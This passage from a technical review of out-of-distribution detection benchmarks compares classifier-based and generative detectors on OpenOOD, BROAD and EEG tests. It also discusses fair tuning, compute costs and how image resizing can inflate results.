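| CIFAR-10 | 0.607 | 0.907 (nearest neighbour) |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 0.845 | 0.818 (DICE) |

The second result is weak evidence that OpenOOD missed a better detector. The four scores don't include MSP with a fitted temperature, which reached 0.837 in OpenOOD v1.5. Including it cuts DiffPath's lead over the best post-hoc score from 0.027 to 0.008. Heng and colleagues also call the ID data TinyImageNet, but their comparison figures match those for ImageNet-200, which OpenOOD treats as a separate dataset. The diffusion model had trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why it did much better on the second test.

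Omissions can also favour generative detectors. The original image experiments with Signal in the Noise, for instance, included no classifier-based scores. Heng and colleagues note that near-OOD tests aren't standard for generative methods, so papers on those methods may leave out the tests on which classifiers do best.

Newer generative detectors may be narrowing the gap with classifier-based ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) combines a diffusion model's reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive its internal features are. It reports an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest baselines, with state-of-the-art results on near-OOD benchmarks. The method needs no labels and no training beyond the diffusion model's own. If these results hold up against strong classifier-based scores, leaving out generative detectors will be harder to justify,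 even for detecting new classes.

### Too few kinds of shift

How much the omission matters depends on which shifts a benchmark includes. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue that most benchmarks, including OpenOOD, focus too heavily on new classes. Researchers then develop detectors that catch only the kinds of inputs they were designed to catch.

They built a benchmark called BROAD, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and 12 OOD datasets covering five kinds of shift:

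- new classes
- adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier
- images produced by generative models
- corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow
- photographs containing objects from at least two training classes

The last kind is the two-animal photograph from the beginning, which many definitions count as in-distribution. Guille-Escuret and colleagues include it because no single label is correct. To check that detectors were responding to the multiple objects, they also collected similar photographs with only one of the selected classes, and the detectors performed close to chance on those.

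The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.955 | 0.597 | 0.659 | 0.838 | 0.713 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
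| Mixture of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

On a benchmark of new classes, the Mahalanobis score from the last layer would rank first among these five scores and the all-layer version would rank last. The all-layer version is the best of the five on adversarial attacks and corruptions, but far below chance on photographs with several classes. All five scores come from a single classifier, so the ranking changes with the type of test even when the comparison includes no generative model.

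The last row is a Gaussian mixture that Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted to eight existing scores, using ID images that the classifier labelled correctly. An image counts as unfamiliar if its combination of scores is rare, much as in DoSE. The mixture averaged 0.844 over the five kinds of shift, compared with 0.776 for the best single score, although it was slightly worse on new classes.

BROAD has its own gap because it includes no generative model of the images themselves. Guille-Escuret and colleagues say such modelling is generally difficult because images have so many dimensions. Their results therefore show that classifier-based scores are unreliable across kinds of shift, but not whether a flow or diffusion model would be more reliable.

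### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should give both kinds of detector the same access to labels and OOD data, or report the difference. An experiment with few labels and many unlabelled inputs could favour a flow, and one with a good pretrained classifier could favour a post-hoc score.

OpenOOD provides OOD validation images and automatically chooses the settings that give the best AUROC on them. This advantage appears fairly harmless for simple scores. Lee and Kang found that tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set didn't inflate the results on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, while tuning it on the test dataset inflated AUROC by 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. For the linear rule on all the features, whose large inflation on CIFAR-100 was described earlier, the same tuning on the test dataset inflated AUROC by 7.3 points on ImageNet.

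If classifier-based detectors are tuned on OOD validation images, generative detectors should be too. For instance, a researcher could use those images to choose the compressor for the complexity correction, which depends heavily on that choice. The alternative is to give neither kind any OOD data, as Bomatter and Gouk did. They used published settings for ODIN and ASH, but this approach isn't perfectly neutral either, because earlier researchers had developed those settings on image benchmarks.

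The compute that detectors need varies too much within each kind to justify excluding all generative detectors. The slowest diffusion-based detector in Heng and colleagues' comparison was not the best on average across 12 pairs of datasets.

| Detector | Network evaluations per image | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 0.865 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 1,000 | 0.689 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 0.746 |
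| MSMA | 10 | 0.945 |
| DiffPath, trained on CelebA | 10 | 0.931 |

LMD hides parts of an image and measures how well the model fills them in, while MSMA uses the size of the model's estimated density gradients at several noise levels. DiffPath takes about 0.25 seconds per step for a batch of 256 small images, so ten steps take roughly 0.01 seconds per image, far less than the 0.36 seconds Bomatter and colleagues needed to compute a likelihood. Zhang and colleagues found that several classifier-based scores, including nearest neighbour, are also slow, taking orders of magnitude longer than the simplest scores.

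Comparisons of generative scores should also use the same model where possible. When Heng and colleagues changed only the data used to train DiffPath's diffusion model, the average AUROC ranged from 0.838 with SVHN to 0.931 with CelebA. If two papers use different models, a difference of that size may come entirely from the models.

*Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle et al., 2026) proposes a protocol in which every detector uses the same family of trained diffusion models, preprocessing and data splits. It also counts how many times each detector runs the network or computes a Jacobian per image.

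It matches noise levels as well, because the same step number can mean different amounts of noise in different models. If the noisy image is ax + bε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, the protocol describes its noise level by

λ = log(a²/b²).

With a² = 0.9 and b² = 0.1, λ is log 9, or about 2.20. Detectors tested at the same λ receive images with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The protocol compares only diffusion-based detectors, so a comparison that includes classifiers would still need rules for labels and pretraining data.

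The EEG averages show that one statistic isn't enough to represent generative detection, even when all the statistics come from the same model. A reasonable minimum would include raw likelihood, a correction such as typicality, and at least one score based on the noise or the path. These scores can often share the step that takes the most compute, so testing several needn't take several times as much.

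Benchmarks should also report results separately for each type of shift. On TUAB, raw likelihood averages 0.939 for changed references, 0.741 for shuffled channels and 0.241 for low-pass filters. It would therefore look excellent on a benchmark with only reference changes and useless on one with only low-pass filters. Its overall average of 0.522 is far from its score on either of those shifts.

Preprocessing needs particular care. The resizing effect described at the beginning comes from Heng and colleagues' tests of DiffPath, whose diffusion model takes 64×64 images. They first enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and shrank the CelebA ones, and the AUROC was 0.999. When they instead shrank the CelebA images to 32×32 before enlarging both sets, so that both had similar blur, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

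The AUROC also fell from 0.999 to 0.841 with CIFAR-10 as ID and Textures as OOD, and the average over all 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850. An average of 0.942 would have nearly matched MSMA's 0.945, while 0.850 is below LMD's 0.865, so a choice about resizing could have changed which method seemed worth pursuing.

Resizing artefacts can also make detection trivial for classifiers, so Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of two datasets from OpenOOD v1.5. Generative detectors may be especially vulnerable because many respond strongly to low-level detail. Bomatter and colleagues avoided the problem by shrinking CelebA images to 32×32 and training their models at that size. A useful check for any new benchmark would be to process ID images in the same way as the OOD images and see whether the detector flags them.

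### The unmeasured cost on OpenOOD

We found no study that has run a full set of generative detectors on OpenOOD. Järve and colleagues added a density of classifier features, and Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath on two near-OOD tests. Neither study covers the range of existing flow-based and diffusion-based scores, so nobody has measured how much OpenOOD's rankings would change if these were included.

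In results from other papers, Signal in the Noise reached 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, almost the same as ViM's 0.945 in OpenOOD's setup. MSMA reached 0.957 on SVHN and 0.986 on Textures, two of OpenOOD's four far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The best average for a post-hoc score over all four sets is 0.935, so MSMA might rank first among detectors that leave the classifier unchanged if it also did well on MNIST and Places365, for which Heng and colleagues give no results.

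The top of the near-OOD ranking for CIFAR-10 is less likely to change, because MSMA reached only 0.615 on CIFAR-100. There is too little evidence to make even a rough prediction about generative models of raw images on ImageNet.
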